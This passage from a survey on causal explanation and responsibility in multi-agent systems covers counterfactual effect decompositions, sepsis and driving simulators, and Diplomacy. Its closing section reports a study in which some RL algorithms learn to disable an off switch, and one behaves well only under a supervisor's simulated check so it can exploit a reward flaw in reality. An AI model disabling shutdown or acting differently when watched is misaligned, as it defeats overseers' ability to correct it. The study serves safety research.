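When a game has several equilibria, a question about it can have several answers. In the first equilibrium, no graduates apply, so the program could have any policy towards them. Depending on that policy, a worker secretly sent to university could average anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore give the answer as a set of values, one for each equilibrium, and one can check whether a claim holds in all of them. An explanation of what happened to a particular worker has to include which equilibrium the players were in.

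The model also needs a rule for how players choose their policies. Each player can choose the best response to the others' policies, or settle for one with a good enough result. This version assumes that all players know the true probabilities and payoffs, so it doesn't cover the baseball managers who misjudge each other.

An agent that takes the others' policies as given may need to know very little about them. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, by Frans Oliehoek, Stefan Witwicki and Leslie Kaelbling (2021), identifies what is enough for an agent that deals with one part of a large system. For example, the rest of a city affects a program that controls the traffic lights at one junction only through the cars that arrive, so the program needs to predict arrivals but not what happens on every other street. To predict them as well as possible, it may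 have to remember some of its local history, since cars that it let through earlier can hold up traffic elsewhere and change what comes back. The researchers use d-separation to find which part of that history is enough. Given that part, the probabilities of the arrivals summarize everyone else's influence, and the program can plan exactly as well as if it had modelled the whole city. This tells us what to include when explaining the program's choice, but not which of the other junctions caused a traffic jam.

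### Which agent's action was a cause

After a failure, people usually want to know who caused it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this question in a kind of MDP where several agents each see only part of the situation.

The analysis starts from a puzzle about a bodyguard and an assassin. The bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. The assassin sees this and adds poison, and the man survives. But the assassin never wanted to kill him, and would only poison coffee that already contained the antidote.

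By Halpern's definition, the antidote is an actual cause of the man's survival, because if we hold the poisoning fixed and take away the antidote, he dies. Yet without the antidote, he would not have been poisoned. Holding the brake off gave a sensible answer in the automatic brake example, but here the variable we hold fixed is a response to the action we are testing.

One remedy is to rule out abnormal situations, such as the assassin poisoning coffee without an antidote in it. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe other cases where the definition gives odd causes even with this remedy. Their own definition adds a variable for each agent's information state, the part of the history so far that the agent's policy uses. The assassin's information state includes the antidote, so the model represents the poisoning as a response to it.

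To see how often this matters, they simulated Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They checked each definition against counterfactual eligibility, a requirement meant to capture how agents' actions depend on one another. In a version with 12 actions per game, Halpern's definition violated the requirement for at least two actions in most games. The simpler test of whether the outcome would have happened without the action violated it for at least three.

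The choice of definition also affects how much responsibility each agent gets. Under the responsibility score that Nashed and colleagues used, an action scores lower if changing it could alter the outcome only together with other changes. If a nurse skips one safety check that would have saved a patient, the nurse's responsibility is 1. If the nurse skips two checks and both were needed to save the patient, each omission gets 1/2, so the nurse seems less responsible after making more mistakes. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose scores that an agent can't lower in this way and that also account for how many actual causes the agent contributed to. In Goofspiel, correcting for the broken requirements changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the scoring method.

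The definitions often disagree in the experiment, but it can't show that the new one is right. The requirements come from the same researchers' views about a handful of stories, and no one asked Goofspiel players whom they would blame.

Some accounts of responsibility ask whether a group could have prevented the outcome, instead of whether the group caused it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two questions by turning a causal model into a game. Each agent's possible actions are the values its variable can be set to, so choosing a strategy amounts to making interventions. An agent whose variable depends on another agent's variable has to move after that agent.

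One example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The car would have crashed if the detector had not signaled, because the assistant would have kept driving, or if the assistant had ignored the signal. The signal and the braking are both causes of the safe outcome, and in the corresponding game the detector and the assistant each have a strategy that leads to a crash. The driver has no such strategy, because the only alternative to driving on was to brake. An explanation of why there was no collision can therefore leave out the driver's choice to keep going.

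Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions are an actual cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. This proviso matters in the detector example, where the detector's silence leads to a crash only because the assistant relies on the signal. The result therefore depends on having the right equation for the assistant's behaviour. Unlike a causal game, their model has no utilities, so it shows what the agents were able to do but not why they would do it.

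### The part of an effect that passes through chosen agents

An agent's action can affect an outcome mostly through other agents' responses. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the effect passes through the later actions of selected agents.

Suppose an AI system and a clinician are treating a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The system starts with treatment C, both make further decisions over the next few days, and the patient dies. We want to know what would have happened if the system had started with treatment E. The table gives made-up chances of survival for this patient, with the later actions either as they were or as they would have been after E.

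| First treatment | Clinician's later actions | System's later actions | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | As they were | As they were | 0 |
| C | As after E | As they were | 0.2 |
| C | As they were | As after E | 0.1 |
| C | As after E | As after E | 0.4 |
| E | As they were | As they were | 0.3 |
| E | As after E | As after E | 0.8 |

The total counterfactual effect of E is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, but E would have given the patient only a 0.3 chance if both had carried on exactly as they did. A reader who saw only the total effect could conclude that C was a terrible choice.

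To find the effect that passes through the clinician, we have to think about three situations. In the first, the system gives E and everyone responds naturally, and we note what the clinician does. The second is what really happened. In the third, the system gives C and makes the same later decisions as in reality, but the clinician acts as in the first situation. The agent-specific effect compares the third with the second. For a chosen group of agents N, an alternative action a and an outcome y, it is

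effect through N = P(y, with the action as it was, N's later actions as after a, and all others' as they were | τ) − P(y | τ)

where τ is the record of what happened. The second term is always 1 or 0, because we know the outcome. In the table, the clinician-specific effect of E on survival is 0.2 and the system-specific effect is 0.1.

The nested counterfactuals for the recommender used only two situations, one for each post. Researchers use the same approach to measure path-specific effects, where a change travels along only some arrows of the graph. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why it doesn't work well here. Suppose we cut the arrow from the first treatment to the patient's condition, so that the clinician sees the system choose E while the patient's body responds to C. A clinician who ignores the system's choices and looks only at the patient would see no change, so the measured effect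 would be zero, even though E would have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions.

Keeping that arrow and fixing only the system's later actions causes the opposite problem. Suppose the clinician never overrides the system. If the first treatment is E and all later actions stay as they were, the patient's chance of survival is 0.3. The path-specific effect through the clinician would then be 0.3, although this clinician did nothing. The agent-specific effect would correctly be zero, because it compares outcomes with the first treatment still set to C.

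In the third situation, the clinician might treat low blood pressure after C that only E would have produced. Nobody could set this up with a real patient, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that data alone, even from experiments, generally can't determine the effect.

### One order for all the dice

Calculating the effect anyway requires an assumption called noise monotonicity. We put each variable's possible values in order. For any fixed values of the variable's parents, a higher value of the noise must then never lead to a lower value of the variable.

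The recommender with one pair of dice per user meets this condition. After either post, lower rolls of the opinion die make the user stirred and higher rolls leave them calm. We could therefore use a click on the political post to judge whether the same user would have clicked on the plain one.

Any MDP with several agents has a model of this kind that reproduces all its ordinary probabilities, so observed data can never disprove the assumption. The assumption restricts only the counterfactuals. If a variable has more than two values, someone also has to choose their order. This is easy for "mild, moderate, severe", but eight different treatments have no obvious order.

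Under this assumption, the program samples noise values consistent with what happened. For each sample, it simulates the first situation, records the chosen agents' actions and uses them to simulate the third. The estimate is the average over the samples.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters in a small game where they knew the true model. Six agents move through a network of points and try to end up with two at each of three exits. From 500 failed attempts, the researchers picked 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. The estimates remained fairly good when the program's values for how often each agent moved at random were off by up to 0.05. The errors could be large when the program used a wrong order for the moves, although reversing the correct order did little harm.

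The second test used a simulator of sepsis treatment. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician can override it. The researchers trained the two on slightly different versions of the simulator, so that the system recommended antibiotics more often than the clinician did and recommended vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, less often. They also set how much the clinician trusted the system. From simulations in which the patient died, they selected 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the chance of avoiding death by at least 0.8.

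The effect through the clinician fell as trust increased and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the system. The path-specific effect remained positive even then, as in the example above. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the system's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Most of the apparent benefit of those actions could therefore have come from what the clinician would have done next.

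These results support the definition more than they support any particular estimate. The simulated clinician is a program with an adjustable level of trust, and nobody knows the true counterfactuals in the simulator. Repeating the analysis with five other random orders gave similar patterns, which makes the trend more credible. But the game with the exits shows that individual estimates can be far off when the order is wrong, and a hospital inquiry would rely on such an estimate because it would be about one patient.

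### Dividing the whole effect

The clinician-specific and system-specific effects in the table add up to 0.3, but the total effect is 0.8. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, account for the rest. They first split the total into a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state, which here is the patient's condition:

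total effect = effect through all later actions − reverse state-specific effect

The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the outcome when we switch the first treatment back to C but let everyone act as they would after E. In the table, this lowers the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.4, a change of −0.4. The effect through both agents together is 0.4, so the total effect is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8.

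The part through the state can also be measured directly, by changing C to E and holding all later actions as they were. This gives 0.3, but 0.4 + 0.3 is 0.7, which is 0.1 less than the total effect. The difference arises because the new later actions suit a patient who has had E, so switching to them adds 0.5 after E but only 0.4 after C.

The formula adds up because it changes the later actions first and the first treatment second. The effects would also add up to 0.8 if the treatment were changed first, with 0.3 through the state and 0.5 through the agents. The agents' share of the effect is 50 percent in the formula's order and 62.5 percent in the reverse order, and nothing about the patient determines which order is right. The same choice arose in the recommender example.

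The next step divides the agents' 0.4 between the clinician and the system. Here the researchers avoid choosing an order by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. It adds the agents one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference that each one makes. The clinician adds 0.2 when first and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when second, which averages 0.25. The system adds 0.1 when first and 0.2 when second, which averages 0.15. In general, for n agents, agent j's share is

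φ_j = sum over all groups S without j of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (effect through S and j − effect through S)

where |S| is the number of agents in the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in S come before j.

The Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the effect through all the agents.
- An agent that makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
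- Agents that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- An agent's share depends only on the differences it makes, and never falls when they grow.

The separate effects rarely meet the first condition. Across 8,728 alternative actions from the sepsis simulator, the clinician-specific and system-specific effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent.

### A failed treatment in the simulator

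In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI system's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden it and given antibiotics with vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the system, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. The system accounts for more of the 0.374 than the clinician does.

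Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these numbers to assign blame. We might expect a clinician to foresee what a drug does to a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will react afterwards. Leaving out the system's share would give the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision. The method can't support that much precision, because the split between agents and state depends on the order of the changes. The figure is still useful for showing that about a quarter of the harm to the patient from the clinician's mistake, counted this way, came from how the system would have responded to a better decision.

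The part of the effect that passes through the patient's condition can also be divided among the patient's states at different times. Each state's share depends on how much knowing the noise at that point would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the failed treatment, the state at step 13 received almost the entire share. Across 437 other alternative actions, a few states usually received most of the total.

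An investigator can use this to choose which moments to examine more closely, but it is a poor guide to which ones to mention in an explanation. If the patient's condition at some step followed with certainty from the step before, its share of the effect would be zero, even if the whole effect passed through it. When nothing in a model is random, the method can't divide the effect at all.

### A planner with no share of the effect

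The same researchers tried the decomposition on two robots in a simulated grid. A large language model acts as a planner and tells the robots which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. Some coloured squares impose random penalties, which are much smaller for a robot carrying an object of the same colour.

In the original run, both robots delivered pink objects. An intervention then made the second robot pick up a green object, against the planner's instructions. The planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point, and the first robot carried on as before. The Shapley value attributed all of the effect through the agents to the second robot, and none to the first robot or the planner.

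The first robot's zero makes sense because it did nothing different. The planner also gets zero, even though its new instruction sent the second robot to the green delivery point, because it can't move objects itself. A new instruction has no effect when we hold the second robot's movements at what they were, and it is no longer needed when we set them to what they would have been. A manager who only gives orders or a friend who only gives advice would also get zero.

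An agent with a score of zero may therefore still belong in an explanation. The method shows whose actions carried the effect to the outcome. To find who influenced those actions, we need to look for arrows between the agents, as the reasoning patterns for manipulation and signalling do.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly, because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. A clinician and an AI system can form four groups, counting the empty one, while 20 agents can form more than a million. Triantafyllou and colleagues used only a few agents and a few dozen steps, and argue that many cases of people working with AI systems are this size.

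### Scores for collective behaviour

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) aims to make broader claims about groups of trained agents. The method combines a structural causal model with Shapley values estimated from random samples of groups, and turns the results into sentences for users. It also calculates a synergy index, meant to separate what the agents achieve together from what they contribute individually. In the sepsis table, for example, the clinician and the system are worth 0.2 and 0.1 separately but 0.4 together, so 0.1 comes from the combination. Shapley values don't show this 0.1 separately, because they split it equally between the two.

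Weinberg tested the method in four settings, some cooperative and some competitive. The synergy index reached 0.461 in cooperative tasks. The calculations took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. If the scores are right, that speed would make explanations practical while a system is running.

The evidence that the scores are accurate is weak. Weinberg concludes that the method attributes outcomes accurately because the scores had an average size of 5.07 and a standard deviation below 0.05. The low standard deviation shows that the scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Testing their accuracy requires a system in which each agent's contribution is already known, like the game with six agents and three exits, where the researchers could compare each estimate with the true value.

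## Explaining by simulation instead of a fixed diagram

Most of the methods described so far rely on a graph that someone drew or a program learned in advance. In traffic, such a graph would be out of date within seconds. A car directly ahead affects the driver behind it until it turns off, and a car in the next lane starts to affect that driver when it begins to change lanes. With 20 vehicles there are 380 possible links from one to another, and most don't matter at any given moment.

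Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that a structural causal model of a multi-agent scene would be hard to keep readable, could grow too large to use and might need frequent recalculation. Their method, CEMA, instead uses a model that can simulate how the scene might continue. Such models are widely available for self-driving cars, which have to predict the traffic around them.

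### How people choose a cause

A simulation produces far more detail than people want in an explanation, so CEMA selects causes using a rule from psychology. People say that a lit match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, suggests that people prefer "portable" causes, which are associated with the effect across a range of similar circumstances.

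The counterfactual effect size model, which Quillien and Lucas (2023) present in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, builds on this idea. People imagine alternatives that are not too different from what happened, and choose the cause that is most strongly correlated with the outcome across them. If the cause C and the effect E are each either present or absent, the correlation is

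strength of C = [P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)] / √[P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × P(E) × (1 − P(E))]

We can imagine many versions of the day of the fire, with enough oxygen in 99 percent of them and, independently, a lit match in 10 percent. The forest burns only when both are present. The match has a strength of 0.99 and the oxygen 0.03. Both are actual causes, because the fire would not have happened if either had been missing. Nashed and colleagues had to decide in advance to treat factors like oxygen as background, but here this follows from the calculation.

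An effect size normally requires many observations, but people judge events that happened only once. According to UC Santa Barbara, Quillien proposes that people use the alternatives they imagine as data. People may not make exactly this calculation, though. In an experiment in *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), a new model performed as well as the leading ones, and it also specifies the mental steps involved.

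### Rewinding a lane change

In one of CEMA's test scenes, a blue self-driving car is in the right-hand lane. Another car cuts in from the left and slows down to turn right at a junction. The blue car moves into the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA finds an answer in four steps:

1. It rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued. In each one, it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the predictions of the blue car's planning program, which then chooses what the blue car does.
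3. It records whether the blue car changed lanes, how well it met each of its goals and what the other vehicles did.
4. It ranks the possible causes by how strongly they go with the lane change.

Some causes lie in the blue car's goals, such as saving time and avoiding collisions. To find these, CEMA rewinds to just before the lane change and calculates

effect on a goal = average score in futures with the action − average score in futures without it

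Other causes are the actions of other vehicles. To find these, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the blue car's previous action. Suppose the other car slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the blue car changes lanes in 54 of them. In the remaining 40, the other car keeps its speed and the blue car changes lanes in only four. The correlation between slowing down and the lane change is then 0.79. If a third car accelerates equally often whether or not the blue car changes lanes, the correlation between its acceleration and the lane change is zero, and the explanation can leave it out.

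CEMA has many such features to compare, so it uses logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for how much it changes the odds of the action when the other features stay the same. CEMA also analyses the time before the lane change starts separately from the time after. The other car was faster than the blue car before cutting in and slower afterwards, so averaging its speed over the whole scene could hide both facts.

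CEMA's first answer to the passenger is that changing lanes will shorten the time to the goal. When asked why, it adds that the other car will be slower, and then that the other car will decelerate and turn right. If the other car had not cut in, the blue car would have gone straight. The first answer gives the purpose of the action, and the others give what the blue car responded to. An action influence model can't provide both when the cause of the response isn't on the path from action to reward.

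The calculation for goals has a weakness, however, because Gyevnar and colleagues base it on randomized trials, but the planner doesn't change lanes at random. In the invented example, suppose that when the other car slows down, the journey takes 12 seconds with a lane change and 18 without. When the other car keeps its speed, the journey takes 11 seconds either way. The average is then 11.9 seconds in the futures with a lane change and 12.0 in those without, so changing lanes seems to save almost nothing. This happens because the blue car usually stays in its lane when the road ahead is clear, just as the physicians in the clinic example gave treatment A to their oldest patients.

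Forcing the blue car to make each choice in all 100 futures would show an average saving of 3.6 seconds. Rewinding only to the moment before the lane change reduces the problem, because the other car has already cut in, though its later behaviour can still vary. In the real test, CEMA identified time as the most important goal.

### Tests of CEMA

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenes, and the causes it selected agreed with expert explanations. Those explanations came from an earlier paper that shares two authors with the CEMA paper, so they aren't fully independent.

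Three further tests varied the conditions:

- The number of simulated futures ranged from 5 to 100, with 50 repetitions for each number. CEMA found the right causes even with few futures.
- The lane-change scene grew to 20 vehicles, described by 180 features, most of which had no influence on the blue car. CEMA still found the same main causes.
- The predictions about other vehicles became less and less accurate, over 21 settings. The weights hardly changed.

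For the last test, the researchers used a technique that CEMA always applies to some extent. It adds a number α to each path's probability and rescales the results, so that even paths with almost no chance appear in some futures. If a vehicle has three possible paths with probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0, the usual setting of α = 0.1 changes them to 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. At the highest setting, 31.62, all three are close to one in three.

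The stability may partly come from using regression. A feature's regression weight depends mainly on how the blue car responds to it, whereas a correlation also depends on how common the feature is. The test also changed only how often other vehicles took particular actions, not the rules by which the blue car responds. Those rules were correct by design because the simulator used the same planner that CEMA was explaining.

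To compare CEMA with human explanations, the researchers asked 54 people to explain the scenes. They selected 25 of the best answers for each scene and mixed them with five of CEMA's. Another 200 people then rated random samples from the mixture on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold type, with a note that they came from the car.

Overall, the ratings of human and CEMA explanations didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21). The paper's main text reports that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were unmarked, but the coefficients in the appendix imply something else. For people with no experience of driving automation, they give these averages:

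| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's marked in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| CEMA's not marked | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's small advantage therefore appears only when people knew which explanations came from the car.

People who answered questions about trust after seeing the explanations gave ratings 0.11 points higher than those who answered before. The difference was significant, but it can't be credited to CEMA alone because everyone saw human explanations too. Trust was low both before and after, with agreement that self-driving cars are reliable and always correct averaging 2.30 and 2.32. Unlike the StarCraft II studies, this one didn't test whether people could predict the agent's actions.

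### Letting a language model ask the questions

The researchers also asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to explain the four scenes from written descriptions. It identified the causes in two scenes and failed in the other two. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, AXIS, which gives a language model access to a simulator so that it can test possible causes.

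The language model receives a text description of what happened and the user's question. In each round, it chooses one of four requests:

- remove a vehicle,
- add a vehicle with a given starting point and destination,
- make a vehicle do something else at a given time, or
- report what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The simulator runs the change and returns the new movements and rewards as text. The language model drafts an explanation from these results, then chooses another request. After ten rounds, or earlier if it signals that it has enough information, it writes a final explanation from all the rounds so far. In one example, the program removes the car that cut in, and the queried car stays in its lane. The program then forces the queried car to stay in its lane with the other car present, which reduces safety and efficiency. The final explanation is that the other car blocked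 the queried car's path and slowed it down.

Removing one vehicle at a time can miss a cause when another cause would have the same effect. Suppose two slow cars are ahead, and either is enough to make the blue car change lanes. If we remove just one, the blue car will still change lanes, so neither slow car seems to matter. CEMA would do better, because if each car were slow in half of the futures, independently of the other, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the lane change.

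Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenes, each with up to five vehicles and up to three questions. Five scenes had normal driving, two had a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. They ran AXIS with five language models and compared it with the same models working without a simulator. The methods section lists OpenAI's o1 as the fifth model, but the results list o4-mini instead.

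Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations, and no people did. It rated how satisfying each explanation was and how well it matched an expert's, both from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first number in each cell is the score without the simulator and the second is the score with AXIS.

| Language model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
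|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but most other results are mixed. With no explanation, the judge predicted the goal correctly 56 percent of the time and the next action 53 percent. It predicted both slightly less accurately with the explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS. The researchers think the longer explanations from reasoning models may have confused the judge. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points for the predictions and 0.3 points for correctness, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

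The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. The judge scored the draft from every round, and the table uses the one with the best combined score for preference and correctness. The model without a simulator had only one attempt. The highest of five dice rolls averages 5.4, compared with 3.5 for a single roll, so some of the improvement in correctness would appear even if the simulator were useless. However, the researchers report that drafts from individual rounds could also beat the baseline.

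The judge may also score explanations differently than people would. It often gave low scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, details a passenger might not want to hear.

A simulator can only show the effect of a variable if a person or program chooses to change it, so an explanation can miss causes when the language model makes that choice. In the scenes with irrational driving, the models never tested what would happen if a vehicle behaved irrationally. When vehicles were hidden, the models either missed their influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden, although the instructions said that hidden vehicles might be present. In one case, Llama removed a previously untested vehicle and based its next draft on that result, ignoring its earlier findings.

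### Friends and enemies in games

Vehicles on a road mostly try to stay out of each other's way. In other settings, agents may want to help some agents and harm others, and an action can affect how they treat each other later. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, argue that explanations in these settings have to work at three levels:

- Strategic: what an agent gains depends on what others do.
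- Situational: the state of the game and the agents' policies can give them reasons to cooperate or compete.
- Diplomatic: an action tells others something about the agent, which may change how they behave later.

The main example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight for territory. In the version used, players can't talk, so they can communicate only through their moves. In one position, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey stop Italy from capturing Constantinople.

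To explain a move like this, the program simulates the next turn many times. It reports the move's average result for every player, which shows that Austria's move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy, and each opponent's most likely response. It also lets everyone play freely and calculates the correlation between each pair of players' results. A positive correlation suggests shared interests, and a negative one, as between Austria and Italy, suggests conflict.

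A strong player and an intermediate one marked the friends and enemies of one power in each of 30 positions. The rankings from the correlations matched the players' choices about as well as the players matched each other. But a correlation doesn't show that either power is helping the other. If Russia sometimes attacks both Austria and Turkey, their results will rise and fall together even if they never interact. Orner and colleagues say the correlation measures friendliness only when we can assume one agent's actions affect the other's results.

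In a test of the explanations, 23 Diplomacy players each saw a better and a worse strategy before and after an explanation. When the explanation included all three kinds of information, 65 percent became more willing to use the better strategy and none became less willing. Forty-one percent said they better understood how their strategy would affect friends and enemies, compared with 23 percent of those who saw only the likely responses.

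A second study used a game in which three suspects, played by GPT-4, send each other private messages and then accuse or defend one another. After seeing the explanations, 73 percent of the 33 participants moved towards the message with the higher expected result, and 59 percent changed their view of which agent was friendlier to better match the explanation.

These results show that the explanations influenced people, but not that people made better decisions, because the same kind of simulation that produced the explanations also determined which choice counted as better. If the simulations were wrong, people might follow the explanations just as readily.

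### The causal model inside the simulator

CEMA needs causal assumptions even though it doesn't need a fixed causal graph. A driving simulator contains rules for how each vehicle moves and reacts to the others. These rules correspond to the equations in a structural causal model, and the random choice of paths corresponds to the noise. Forcing a vehicle to turn, as AXIS does, is an intervention. The simulator's rules determine what can affect what, although nobody has drawn them as a graph.

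Errors in those rules therefore become errors in the explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on recorded observations could serve as the simulator. Suppose the recordings show cars stopping at a junction but not the colour of the traffic light. The model may learn that the second car stops whenever the first one does, when in fact both stop for a red light. If we then remove the first car, the simulated second car drives on, and the explanation will wrongly be that it stopped because of the car ahead. A model with this flaw could still predict ordinary traffic very well, because the first car's stopping is good evidence that the light is red.

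Orner and colleagues found a simpler error in their own method. To find the most likely actions of language-model agents, they made each agent always choose its most probable next word. This sometimes led to outcomes that were unlikely when the agents chose words with the usual randomness, so the explanation could describe an unlikely future.

Even with a perfect simulator, correlation doesn't show the direction of an effect. Suppose the driver behind brakes whenever the blue car pulls out in front. The braking would correlate strongly with the lane change across the simulated futures, so a ranking by correlation could list the braking as a cause of the lane change. AXIS can avoid this error by forcing the driver behind to brake and checking whether the blue car still changes lanes. But when AXIS changes one vehicle's behaviour, all the others may respond, so it measures the total effect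 and, unlike agent-specific effects, doesn't separate the part that passes through particular agents.

CEMA's "counterfactuals" also differ from those of an SCM, which keep the noise from the actual event. CEMA instead rewinds and draws new random paths. In the recommender example, redrawing the noise for a user who clicked on the political post would give a 0.33 chance that the user would have clicked on the plain post, instead of 7/12. CEMA therefore shows what tends to make the car change lanes from that starting point, which may differ from what made it change lanes this time.

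People also still choose which variables an explanation can mention. CEMA's features include acceleration, relative speed, stopping and common manoeuvres, but not the speed limit. Adding the speed limit wouldn't help, because it is the same in every simulated future and so would have no correlation with the lane change. If a passenger asked why the car took so long to overtake, CEMA's explanation couldn't mention that the car was obeying the limit.

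The designers no longer have to decide which of those variables are connected. This also makes the approach easy to apply to different kinds of agents. Orner and colleagues used the same methods for a neural network, GPT-4 and a program with hand-written rules, because the methods only require being able to run each agent.

Simulation can also reveal causal links that a person might not think to draw. In one of CEMA's scenes, a blue car waits on a side road to join a queue at a red light. A car on the main road stops and leaves a gap, and the blue car pulls in. CEMA ranked this stop as the main cause, but it also identified the stationary car at the front of the queue as a cause. If the front car had moved, the whole queue would have moved, and the driver on the main road could not have let the blue car in.

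## Whether the diagram fits a trained agent

CEMA had access to the blue car's own planner, but someone who draws an influence diagram of a trained agent can't be sure the diagram matches how the agent chooses. It could describe the world, the agent's beliefs about the world, or the objective that training rewarded, and these can differ.

Suppose some users of the calorie program start taking a bus that shakes their fitness trackers and adds steps. A diagram of the world has an arrow from bus travel to step count. A diagram of the program's beliefs has no such arrow, because the program learned from people who walked to work and treats every step as exercise. A diagram of its training might show that the utility was users' reported fitness rather than their actual fitness. The diagram of beliefs can explain why the program recommended a large dinner, which is that it took the user to be active.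 Explaining why the dinner was too large requires the diagram of the world, because only that diagram includes the bus.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the true environment, the agent's model of it and the training objective separately. One diagram can represent all three only if the agent models the environment correctly and pursues exactly what training rewarded.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

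Even a perfect diagram of the environment doesn't settle what an agent will learn to do there. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied Markov decision processes in which something can replace the agent's chosen action with another, such as a supervisor, a safety rule or damage to a robot's motors. They compared four learning algorithms:

- Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. It assumes that the best available action will follow, even if an override would prevent it.
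- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the action its own policy would choose will follow, again ignoring overrides.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really followed, so it accounts for later overrides but not for one that replaces its current action.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more in total, so they account for every override.

In one test, an agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky brings a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the whisky is worth 5, the goal is worth 50, and a drunk agent reaches the goal half the time. Drinking is then worth 5 + 25 = 30, less than the 50 for staying sober. Q-learning would value drinking at 55, because it calculates values as if the agent will make the best move at every later step. In the experiment, Q-learning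 and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, and the other two algorithms learned to avoid it.

In another test, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two disabled it. The assumption that led Q-learning to drink the whisky also kept it from disabling the switch.

In a third test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3, and an aborted task earns −3. The last column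 gives the average reward calculated from these numbers.

| Algorithm | Chosen task | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

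Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An honest agent that chose reality and completed both tasks would average 1.8.

The environment is the same in every row, but the explanations differ. The policy from evolution strategies behaves well in the simulation because doing so gets it past the supervisor, so an explanation has to include the supervisor. Q-learning would produce the same policy without the supervisor, so an explanation of its choices can omit the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw the diagram each algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true one. The diagram for Q-learning is an ordinary MDP without overrides.

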